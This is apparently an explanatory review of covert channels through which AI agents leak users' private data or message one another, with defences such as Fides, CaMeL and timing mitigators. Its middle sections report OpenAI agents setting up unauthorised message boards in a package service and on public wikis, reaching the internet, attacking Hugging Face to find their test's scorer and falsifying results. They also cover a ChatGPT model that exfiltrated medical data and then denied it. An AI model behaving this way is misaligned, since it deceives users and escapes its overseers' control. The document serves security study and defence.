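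The wording of the options mattered as much as their number. When the options overlapped in meaning, accuracy was 62% with four links and 13% with sixteen. The 13% is about twice the accuracy of random guessing and implies a leak of at least 0.04 bits. An observer can learn much more from a directory with separate pages for diabetes and asthma than from a shop with overlapping sections, even if the shop has more categories.

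Liang and colleagues also compared two ways for a site to learn a specific detail, such as a particular cause of stress rather than stress in general. At the fourth level of detail, a site that asked in a single step was right 14% of the time, while one that started with a broad topic and narrowed it down was right 49% of the time. If the narrowing site had to get all four levels right, and the first was right 93.8% of the time, the three later choices were each right about 81% of the time. These errors add up quickly, so a site can't keep narrowing for long without a way to detect and correct its mistakes.

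### Reconstructing questions and profiles

The full attack applied this narrowing to complete tasks. Liang and colleagues tested four agents, each with three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents answered 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of conversation from iKAT, a research dataset. Each of the 26 personas in iKAT has a list of facts, such as where the person lives and what they studied. The attacker saw only the requests that reached its own site, and a language model reconstructed each question and each persona's profile from those requests.

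The researchers scored a reconstructed question by linking it to entries in Wikidata, a public database of concepts, and comparing these with the main concepts in the original. An exact match earned full credit, and a closely related broader or narrower concept earned half. For example, "endocrine disease" would earn half credit if the user had asked about type 2 diabetes. The average F1 was 0.89 for StackExchange questions, 0.79 for questions in the conversations, and 0.80 for profiles.

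| Agent | StackExchange: runs the site could decode | StackExchange: F1 | Conversations: turns the site could decode | Conversations: F1 for questions | Conversations: F1 for profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 0.97 | 89% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 100% | 0.87 | 96% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| IterResearch | 97% | 0.85 | 76% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Open Deep Research | 88% | 0.86 | 73% | 0.82 | 0.73 |

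Results varied more between agents than between the models inside them. Liang and colleagues suggest that agents which call web tools directly expose each decision, while agents that summarise pages or delegate research may hide some of them. Jeong and colleagues also found large differences between agents. On the same questions, the score for matching a question's purpose ranged from 0.54 for Browser-Use to 0.77 for GPT Researcher.

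Two controls, both using Codex with GPT-5.5, support the claim that the information came from the agents' choices. When the researchers replaced each real choice with a random one and left everything else the same, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.10 on StackExchange and from 0.80 to 0.09 on the conversations. A reconstruction based only on the general subject area scored about as low, at 0.13 and 0.12, so the language model was not just guessing what people tend to ask.

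An agent made about six choices per question on average, and the earliest revealed the most. On StackExchange, the first level of narrowing recovered 54% of the original concepts, and five levels recovered 76%. If each step offered four links, and not clicking counted as a fifth outcome, the choices could leak at most about 15 bits per question. That is far too little to spell out a sentence, but it can distinguish some 30,000 cases, and the language model can infer much of the rest from which concepts usually go together.

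Some subjects were much more exposed than others. On StackExchange, F1 was 0.93 for finance and 0.63 for technology. In the conversations, it was 0.89 for health and 0.44 for household matters. In the *AgentTell* experiments, by contrast, agents mostly avoided options that revealed a user's health provider, but they could complete their task without the secret. In the conversations, the user was asking about the health problem itself, so the agent could hardly answer without looking for pages about it.

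### How much the scores depend on the set-up

The F1 scores for questions exclude runs in which the site obtained no usable sequence of choices. Counting those runs as zero lowers the average from 0.89 to about 0.84 on StackExchange and from 0.79 to about 0.66 on the conversations. Codex scored 0.97 in the table but 0.81 in the comparison with random choices because that comparison included every run and used only GPT-5.5.

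The profile scores seem to include such failures already. The site obtained nothing usable from 7% of the conversations with OpenHands, 21% with IterResearch and 26% with Open Deep Research. It recovered 93%, 79% and 74% of the profile facts with those agents, exactly the remainder in each case, and 100% with Codex. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the site recovered every recorded fact about a persona whenever it obtained anything usable. That would be remarkable, since the site saw only which topics an agent chose, and the facts include details such as the university a person graduated from. About a quarter of the facts the site inferred were also wrong. The profile result needs independent replication more than the result for single questions does.

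Agents in daily use would also encounter such a site much less often. Liang and colleagues ran the tasks on a stored copy of the web with about 42,000 pages, collected in September and October 2026. They used trial runs to find which pages agents opened early in each task, then added a link to the attacker's site to 2,600 of those pages, or about three per task. The 94% share of decodable runs on StackExchange therefore applies when the link is on pages the agent is likely to read. A real attacker would have to get links onto the right pages without knowing what users were going to ask. The owner of a popular reference site would find this much easier because the site already has visitors.

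To build a profile, the attacker must also link several visits to the same user. This is easy if the agent signs in or keeps cookies, but harder if it starts each task with a clean browser.

Liang and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones on the same tasks, but each method had a different target and measure. A version of Jeong and colleagues' method assigned StackExchange questions to broad subject groups with an F1 of 0.73, and inferred groups of personal traits from the conversations with an F1 of 0.08. A version of Zhang and colleagues' method picked the right category 43% of the time on StackExchange and 16% on the conversations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these results cannot be compared directly with their own attack's score of 0.89 for recovering concepts. The earlier methods used network traffic and needed no planted links, so they would work in situations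 where the new attack would not.

The comparison with direct theft is also uneven, but it bears on whether stronger models are easier to exploit, a question *Silent Egress* left open. The small model in that study contacted the attacker's server in 88% of runs, while Liang and colleagues got agents with much stronger models to send private data outright in only 0.38% of trials. They counted direct theft only when the entire secret arrived word for word, but allowed partial credit for reconstructed questions. Even so, the gap suggests that newer agents have become much better at refusing to send a secret to a stranger, but will still follow a link that looks useful for their task. The four existing defences Liang and colleagues tried lowered the attack's F1 by no more than 0.03.

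## Reported incidents in which agents' requests carried messages

The experiments did not show whether agents would set up a channel that nobody had asked for. In 2026, OpenAI agents did so several times. Two reports from August describe the best-documented case. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is an independent review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

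### Notes in a package service

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can run programs but isn't supposed to contact other agents or move freely on the internet. The agents still need software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal copy of Artifactory, a storage service made by JFrog. Many sandboxes used the same copy and login details.

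On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it saved a note in Artifactory that read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the service found notes like this one and began leaving their own. The login details OpenAI had given them allowed them to save files, so they didn't have to break in.

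OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which erased the notes. On 8 July, agents started leaving messages again, this time in directory names. Most of these agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. Some of its tasks are probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

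According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could detect each other before any of them sent a message, because Artifactory showed which packages other sandboxes had fetched. This was only a side channel, since the other agents were just installing software. One agent then noticed that it could create directories and reasoned, "Could communicate via cache names!" Its first message asked for ideas about a task it had judged impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They hoped the attack would reveal how the test was scored.

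### Names and addresses as storage

An agent that asks to create a directory has to supply a name as an argument. The service stores the name and shows it to anyone who lists the directories. This is a storage channel, because one agent changes a stored value and another reads it later. In Kemmerer's table, the row for directory names would have an M under "create" and an R under "list". The access rules governed whether an agent could create a directory, but didn't cover what the agent might communicate to another through the name.

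Even an empty directory can carry a long message, because its name can hold a question, the sender's name and a place to reply. The directory's existence alone could signal only one bit.

When OpenAI looked back at its training runs, it found agents using the same technique with web addresses. They put messages into addresses that a shared index page then displayed. In an example OpenAI calls hypothetical but typical, an agent uses one address to identify itself, give its answer to question 12 and ask for the answer to question 19. The address doesn't have to lead anywhere, as long as another agent can read it on the index page.

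Agents also used the directory names to share files, which they cut into encoded fragments, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much information these carried. The two fragments that Wijk and colleagues print each contain 180 encoded characters, or 1,080 bits at the 6 bits per character used earlier for text arguments. If the rest were the same size, the roughly 973,000 fragments that agents stored in the five days to 13 July held about 131 megabytes. That is about 2,400 bits per second, or 2 bits per second for each of the 1,200 agents. The 1985 US standard called rates above 100 bits per second high, so the total was about 24 times that threshold. The true figures are lower if agents stored some files more than once.

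Wijk and colleagues often saw an agent immediately understand a message that seemed to contain too little context, even though the agents had not agreed on a code beforehand. They suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. These observations support Schroeder de Witt's premise that two agents can rely on common knowledge instead of a prior agreement. They are weaker evidence for his claim about single bits, since these agents could write whole sentences and had hundreds of earlier notes to learn from.

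### From the first note to the shutdown

OpenAI took almost ten weeks to shut the channel down for good, although its staff came across it twice in the first seven.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left the first notes and found each other's | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with information from the notes | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
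| 27 June | Shared commands, results and login details | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | An alert on 5 July led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline and rebuilt it |
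| 8 July | Resumed contact through directory names | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool flagged unusual account activity. Responders stopped the tests, linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack and disabled 311 message stores |

Staff investigated the three alerts in the table because agents had scanned a network, overloaded a server and used accounts in unusual ways, not because they had exchanged messages. If the agents had traded a few notes a day and otherwise stuck to their tasks, those alerts would not have gone off. In OpenAI's account, only the team that saw the board in late May noticed it without such an alert.

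On 27 June, by contrast, the tool worked and the responders correctly identified the message board, but they misjudged how much it mattered. OpenAI says that even during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

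To close particular routes, OpenAI removed the shared login details from new sandboxes and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Less than three days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were exchanging messages again, because they could still create directories and read directory names. After 19 July OpenAI removed Artifactory from these sandboxes completely, which is Lampson's first remedy for a covert channel.

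OpenAI also didn't recognise its agents' work at first. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found stolen login details that matched the ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the estimate doesn't show how well the system would detect a different kind of channel.

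### A steady rate of more serious messages

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It searched the agents' recorded reasoning for unauthorised communication with other agents. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly level during training, but more serious forms, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

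The result covers one training run, and OpenAI doesn't state the rates in its text. It plotted the serious cases on an expanded scale, which suggests they were still rare. The method also depends on agents writing down what they intend, so it could have missed an agent that passed on data without mentioning it in its reasoning.

OpenAI believes the habit came from training its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and that they carried this behaviour over to settings where the tool was switched off. Some agents first left notes in shared storage as reminders to themselves or to test the storage. Others found the notes, concluded that other agents were present, and replied. Training then reinforced the behaviour.

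According to OpenAI, the internal research model that restarted the channel on 8 July had been trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed, so the July agents were not new to this kind of channel. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to that model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. These shares don't show which model was more likely to join in, because neither report gives the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI started.

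It is also unclear how often the same models would leave notes in ordinary use. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI gives no such figure for unauthorised messages, and the one for break-ins may not apply to them, because an agent can leave a note without breaking into anything.

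### Posts on a public wiki

While some agents were leaving notes inside OpenAI's network, others were leaving them on a public wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents posted 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German site about programming, under 3,700 names they chose themselves. They exchanged test answers and ways around their restrictions. Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd, worked out what had happened from the posts and inferred that the agents were OpenAI's, which the company later confirmed.

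The agents were supposed only to read the web. According to the researchers, quoted by Reuters, OpenAI had probably given the agents a series of demanding research questions and allowed them to look for answers without posting anything. But the agents were able to leave text behind using only their read access. The researchers found roughly 18,000 posts according to tbreak and more than 15,000 edits according to Reuters, with the count depending on the method.

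According to Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up what looked like spam on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Apart from one last burst in early July, the activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI ended the run. The researchers published their findings on 4 September.

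People then looked for other examples, and Reuters reported at least ten more sites that agents had used in this way. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that Wikimedia discovered this activity itself rather than hearing of it from OpenAI.

### A hidden path out of ChatGPT

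The third case, unlike the package service and the wiki, involved an attacker, and it put users' private data at risk. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a weakness in the environment where ChatGPT runs code and analyses files. OpenAI had designed this environment so that it couldn't send data to the internet, but a background service needed for normal operation still passed requests outside. An attacker could get the model to put private data into those requests.

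The attacker first had to get malicious instructions into the conversation. A user might paste them in, thinking they were a useful prompt from a website, or open a customised version of ChatGPT that already contained them. Check Point, a security company, built such a version, a "personal doctor", as a demonstration. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT showed no warning. When the user asked whether the file had been sent anywhere, it answered that it had not.

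Check Point notes that the attacker's instructions could ask for only the most valuable conclusions from a document, such as a diagnosis or the summary of a contract, rather than the whole text. A narrow channel is therefore more useful to an attacker when the model can summarise. In this demonstration the attacker specified what kind of information to send and the model extracted it, whereas in Schroeder de Witt's argument the agent itself picks out the most damaging fact.

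Check Point published the case on 30 March and describes only demonstrations, not theft from real users. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself when Check Point reported the weakness, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February. In September, Check Point Research reported another covert channel in ChatGPT, which could carry commands between separate accounts.

*OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware) reports an OpenAI test from October 2026 in which agents isolated from each other were asked to communicate and did so through the hardware they shared.

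### Readable notes and missing cases

The package-service and wiki cases show that agents will communicate without permission, but give little evidence of whether they would disguise their messages. The notes in Artifactory were mostly abbreviated English. About 87% of the raw entries were encoded pieces of files, which would look like gibberish to a casual reader, but the agents encoded them to fit whole files into short names. Wijk and colleagues could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified.

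Hiding the notes would also have defeated their purpose, since agents that had never been in contact had to find and understand them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to hide from people. On 13 July, after one agent had posted under another's name by mistake, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which shows who wrote a message and leaves the text readable.

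If the clinic assistant secretly signalled a diagnosis by choosing one of four suitable clinics, the site's log would record a normal visit. The reported incidents don't show whether agents would do this on their own.

The incidents also can't be used to estimate how often agents would reveal their users' private data, because these agents were trying to pass a test. When Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack at its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about or reaching the program that scored their test. Agents did take login details and private files along the way, and posted some where other agents could use them, but they wanted this material because it might help them pass. An agent that has read its user's medical letter usually has no test score to gain by revealing it.

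The independent review covers 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its transcripts date from 7 July or later, so the account of May and most of June relies on OpenAI's own statements. Agents had also falsified the recorded results of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though every instance the reviewers found was a small test.

Because the transcripts were so long, Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

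The largest gap is the cases that nobody has found. People discovered the known ones because a server failed, a moderator saw spam, or researchers searched for similar cases. Nobody has counted how many agents had a similar opportunity and left no message, or left one that nobody recognised, so we can't calculate a rate from these incidents. They also don't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than others. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, and OpenAI gave these researchers access to transcripts that outsiders rarely see. Evidence on the public web may depend on small sites whose owners don't know they have it. None of the owners of the ten further sites answered Reuters' messages.

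## Tests of designs that limit what actions can reveal

OpenAI stopped its agents' messages by removing the package service. Most users want an agent to keep its tools, so researchers have also tested designs that let it use them while revealing less to an observer. Some of these designs inspect each call before it is sent, and others change which calls the observer sees or when the observer sees them.

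### Following a secret to a public tool

Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity and stops labelled data from reaching anyone not cleared for it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to agents in Fides, a Microsoft design.

In the clinic search, the secret is the hospital letter. The tool that opens and searches directory pages is the public tool, because the directory's operator sees every request. The mail tool returns the letter with a label that lists who may read it, here the user and the hospital. Anything the agent derives from the letter gets a label at least as strict. If a note draws on two sources, only people who may read both may read the note. When the model proposes a tool call, the software compares each argument's label with the people who would receive it. The operator is not on the letter's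 list, so the software refuses a search for "diabetes" if the term came from the letter.

Rewording the secret doesn't get it past this check. Nobody can tell which parts of its context a model drew on, so Fides labels the model's output as if it drew on all of them. Once the model has read the letter, everything it writes carries the letter's label, even a vague phrase such as "endocrine condition" that a search for exact words would miss. But a request for the general list of clinics would carry the label too, so the agent could send nothing to the directory for the rest of the session.

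Fides avoids some of this by keeping restricted results in variables. The planning model sees only a variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. A second model, which has no tools, can answer questions about the contents, and its answers go into further variables. In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data this way, to keep planted instructions from the planning model. They relied on the policy checks to protect confidential data.

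### When the secret determines which call the agent makes

Suppose the agent plans to open the diabetes page if the letter mentions diabetes, and the general list if it doesn't. Both web addresses are public text, so a check on the arguments allows both calls. The agent never copies anything from the letter, but the site's operator can tell from the page requested whether the letter mentions diabetes. Older research on programming languages called this an implicit flow.

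Costa and colleagues acknowledge that Fides does not prevent such flows. It guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. For any given sequence of steps, changing the secret must not change what the tools write to places an outsider can read. This does not cover what an outsider learns from the sequence itself. They note that someone who sees the order of tool calls may still infer "limited information", and they leave timing and the length of network packets outside their model. They considered noninterference, which would cover the agent's decisions, but judged it too restrictive. In practice it would forbid any call with a public effect after any call that might have read a secret, so an assistant that read the hospital letter could not browse the web afterward.

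Fides can also relax its rules for short answers. The software can restrict the second model to a yes or no, or to a choice from a short list, and a policy may then release the answer because it carries so few bits. Costa and colleagues did not evaluate this option. It relies on the assumption, which Schroeder de Witt disputes, that leaking a few bits does little harm, yet a single yes or no can reveal whether the tenant defaulted on a loan.

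CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, has the planning model write a short program before it sees any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks labels on its values. The interpreter can track which condition controls each call, which nobody can do inside a language model. In normal mode, CaMeL labels values only by the data they came from, while strict mode also takes into account the conditions that controlled them.

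*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models CaMeL's normal mode and gives a computer-checked proof that it can leak. In Dongol's example, the plan sends the attacker one of two public values, depending on an answer from the second model. Both messages pass the label check, but an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL's developers designed the strict mode to close this channel, but Dongol leaves proving that it does to future work.

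*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports gaps even in CaMeL's tracking of conditions. CaMeL blocks an email sent from inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance. But if the branch changes a variable instead, CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the branch runs. When the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value reveals just as much about the balance. The same thing happens in the two-line program described earlier, where a public variable stays at 0 because a secret number is even.

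The other gap is in the loop outside the interpreter that reruns a program after a policy stops it. Nothing tracks the information this loop receives. Whether the policy stopped an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may leak a bit, and enough attempts can leak the whole secret. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents. The team version has the first gap but not the second, because it doesn't retry, and the paper leaves stronger guarantees of confinement to future work. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels against it and concluded that it "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

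### Stronger guarantees and what they count as a leak

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies the form of noninterference that compares probabilities. The theorem does not cover what the observer learns from whether a program finishes.

Such a guarantee cannot by itself make the clinic search both useful and private, because a program that satisfies it can't open different pages for different diagnoses unless someone deliberately relaxes the diagnosis's label.

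Dongol uses a more lenient standard. He counts a leak only if a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks, but never obeys planted instructions, would not have leaked the same thing. A calendar assistant that is supposed to send the user's free hours to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass this test, though it would fail noninterference. But an assistant that opens the diabetes page because its user has diabetes would also pass. The standard suits prompt injection but does not address the unintended leaks that Shahriar and colleagues measured. It also applies only to agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content, and many agents choose each call as they go.

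Several of Dongol's examples show that whether a design is secure depends on what the observer can see. In one, the user approves the exact wording of each reply, and an injected message gets through only if it matches that wording. The attacker receives the same text whatever the private data is. But if the private data equals the approved reply, the message leaves one step early, and an attacker who can measure timing can detect the difference. In another example, the monitor refuses every message that contains private data. This design is secure unless the attacker can see the refused requests, for instance in an error message.

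### Four defences against an attack that sends no secret text

Liang and colleagues tested four defences against their attack, in which a website infers a user's question from the links an agent opens. They ran each defence with all four agents and all three models.

| Defence | What it does | F1, StackExchange questions | F1, questions in conversations | F1, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
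| Spotlighting | Marks web text as data that the agent should not obey | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Firewalls | Removes suspected instructions from web pages, and unneeded details from outgoing requests | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Task Shield | Allows a call only if it seems to contribute to the user's task | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Fides | Checks labels on outgoing calls | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Besides causing these drops of at most 0.03, the defences reduced the share of runs that the site could decode, by up to seven percentage points. If the runs it could not decode count as zero, F1 for StackExchange questions falls from about 0.84 without a defence to about 0.77 with Spotlighting or Firewalls. For questions in the conversations, Fides has the largest effect, lowering F1 from about 0.66 to about 0.59.

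The attack contains little that these defences would block. Each request contains an address the attacker wrote, so Firewalls finds no private detail to remove. Task Shield approves the visit because it is relevant to the user's question, but the attacker learns something from that relevance.

The Fides test shows that an agent can keep browsing under label checks and still leak, but it doesn't measure what the strictest setting would do. Liang and colleagues labelled the user's question and private context as confidential. Under the cautious rule that Costa and colleagues describe, everything the model derived from them would also be confidential, including its choice of address, so a strict check would have refused nearly every web request. But the agents reached the attacker's site in 92% of the StackExchange runs, so the adapted version of Fides must have let such requests through. Liang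 and colleagues don't specify which rule allowed them.

### Fetching everything and choosing locally

The leak stops only if the requests that an outsider sees do not depend on the secret. The clinic assistant could meet this condition by downloading all four disease pages every time and reading only the one it needs. The operator's log would then be the same for every patient.

Liang and colleagues used this idea to build a remedy called selection-obfuscated retrieval. When the agent opens an outside page, the software fetches everything the page links to, up to a fixed budget, regardless of what the user asked. It stores the copies locally, and the agent follows links among them without sending further requests. If the agent needs something that isn't stored, the software fetches it together with randomly chosen items, in random order.

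This is a form of Lampson's masking, with extra page requests in place of spurious disk accesses, and it adds considerable overhead, as he expected. The number of pages fetched rose from 6.5 to 27.9 per StackExchange question and from 5.9 to 26.4 per turn of conversation. The average time rose from 224 to 285 seconds for the questions and from 173 to 223 seconds for the conversations, a little under 30% in both cases. Fetching the pages doesn't require a language model, but the agents processed 14% to 32% more text.

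Liang and colleagues give no score for answer quality under the remedy. The drop in answer coverage they report, from 0.93 to 0.87, is the attack's effect on an undefended agent. The remedy might not reduce quality, because the local store may hold everything the agent would have read. But a fixed budget could leave out a page the agent would have opened, so the effect still needs measuring.

### What the remaining 0.39 means

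With the remedy in place, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for StackExchange questions, from 0.79 to 0.30 for questions in the conversations, and from 0.80 to 0.39 for profiles. F1 combines precision and recall, and the remedy sharply lowered only one of them, so an F1 of 0.39 does not mean that the attacker recovered 39% of the private information.

| | Share of true items recovered, before and after | Share of recovered items that were true, before and after |
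|---|---|---|
| StackExchange concepts | 92% → 91% | 87% → 29% |
| Profile facts | 87% → 99% | 75% → 27% |

The attacker still named nearly everything true about the user, but also named more than twice as many false items. The false items protect the user if the attacker needs to know which items are true. They help less if suspicion alone can harm the user, as when an insurer prefers to avoid anyone who might have a serious illness.

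The score also doesn't measure how much the attacker learned from the agent. An attacker who ignored the agent's behaviour and listed every topic on his site would also recover most of the true items, along with many false ones. Liang and colleagues don't report what such a list would score. Their earlier controls, which used random choices or only the general subject area, scored between 0.09 and 0.13, but neither listed every topic.

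What the software fetches still reveals some information. The first page the agent opens depends on the user's question, so fetching all its links can't hide that page's subject. Adding random topics also protects less than fetching everything. Suppose there are 100 equally likely topics, so identifying the one the agent needs takes 6.6 bits of information. If each batch contains that topic and three others drawn at random, one batch narrows the possibilities to four. That leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the attacker has gained 4.6 bits.

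If the agent needs the same topic again and the software draws new false topics, the attacker can look for topics that appear in both batches. Each of the three original false topics has only a 3-in-99 chance of being drawn again, so usually only the true topic appears in both. Reusing the same false topics would prevent this. Liang and colleagues tested the remedy with their existing attack and describe no version that tries to filter out the false topics, so a better attack might score above 0.39.

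The approach also works only for actions that are harmless to repeat. An assistant can read four disease pages to hide which one its user wants, but it can't book appointments at four clinics for the same purpose.

### A filter for outgoing messages

In May 2026, Metere proposed a filter that changes what the agent sends out instead of restricting what it may fetch. He tested it with fifteen programs that hide bits in text, images, sound or timing. With every part of the filter switched on, he measured zero remaining capacity for fourteen of them.

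For text, the tests covered invisible characters, look-alike letters, spacing, repeated punctuation, the order of fields in structured data, encoded blocks and the choice between synonyms. For pictures and sound, they covered tiny changes in colour, the order of a batch of images, and tones too high to hear or too quiet to notice. The exception was the average brightness of an image, which the filter can't make the same for all images without ruining them. It instead rounds brightness to one of eight levels, which limits this channel to 3 bits per image.

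The tests do not cover tool choice as a channel. The filter may remove hidden characters from the clinic assistant's request for the diabetes page, but the request still goes to that page. Similarly, rewording a search query without changing its meaning leaves the diagnosis in it. Metere lists message size as a possible channel but gives no result for it.

Rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Metere reduced the measured capacity to zero only with full enforcement, which releases messages at a constant rate and so delays them. This rule keeps messages at least one interval apart, but an agent could still leave a visible gap by deliberately waiting longer. Filler messages could cover such gaps, but the filter doesn't send any by default.

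The default settings are much weaker in other ways too. To avoid damaging legitimate messages, they remove only features that ordinary messages don't need, and they cut the measured capacity of the text channels by 60.2% on average. Channels that used spacing, punctuation, synonyms or encoded blocks kept their full capacity, although the filter flagged every trial. Each text result is based on 20 trials, and Metere's company sells the product that contains the filter.

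### Checking tool calls at a gateway

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a system that uses much coarser labels. SAMOS works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and sends every tool call through one gateway. A developer or administrator marks what each tool reads, and separately what it writes, as high or low confidentiality. The gateway keeps a single label for the whole session and updates it after each call.

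Ntousakis's one case study concerns GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss it. A user asks an agent to handle the issues reported in a public project. One issue contains hidden instructions to collect information from the user's private projects and publish it. Under SAMOS, reading the public issues marks the session as low. When the agent then tries to open a private project, the gateway blocks the call.

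The gateway blocks the agent before it reads the secret, so the agent can't leak it through later choices either. This protects the secret better than checking the arguments of each outgoing message. But the gateway would also block an agent that legitimately needs a private file to answer a public question. Ntousakis suggests that separate agents could handle public and private material in separate sessions.

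Whether SAMOS could stop the clinic leak depends on how someone labels the browser. The agent opens a web page to read it, but the request also adds a line to the website's log. If the label covers only what the agent reads, SAMOS might still let a session that already contains the hospital letter open the diabetes page. If the label treats the browser as a public writing tool, the gateway could block it, which would close the channel but also stop the agent's search.

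Ntousakis acknowledges that people must add the labels by hand and that two levels may be too few. A single tool may read both public and private projects, so it would have to be split in two or report the confidentiality of what it returns. The thesis contains no measurements of leakage, delay or lost tasks, so the case study shows only that the gateway's rules would block this attack.

### Controlling when calls leave

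An agent can also reveal information by when it acts, even if every call is harmless. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the timing of one visible action can in principle carry unlimited information, because an observer with a better clock can tell more moments apart.

Adding random delay is the easiest response. It makes each signal less certain, but the results on queues showed that this lowers the channel's rate without bringing it to zero. A fixed schedule is stronger. If the software sends one request every ten seconds, whether or not the agent has one to make, the timing reveals nothing. But the agent then has to wait for its turn, and the software has to generate dummy requests for the empty slots.

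Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, put a program inside a mitigator that delays the program's outputs so that their timing can carry only a bounded amount of information. The designer can choose any bound, but the delays reduce performance. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, describe the method as predicting the timing from past behaviour and then enforcing the prediction. An observer learns something new from the timing only when a prediction is missed.

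In a simple version, the software releases one tool call every two seconds and doubles the interval whenever the agent has no call ready. The interval can double at most seven times in a five-minute run, because each new interval is twice as long as the last. There are 809,405 possible patterns of releases and misses, so the timing can carry at most 19.6 bits. The formula for queues in the earlier section allows about 80 bits over the same five minutes when a tool takes two seconds on average.

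Twenty bits are still enough to encode a diagnosis, but the total grows slowly because misses become rarer as the intervals lengthen. Delays grow too, because after a few slow steps every later call, even a quick one, has to wait for a long interval.

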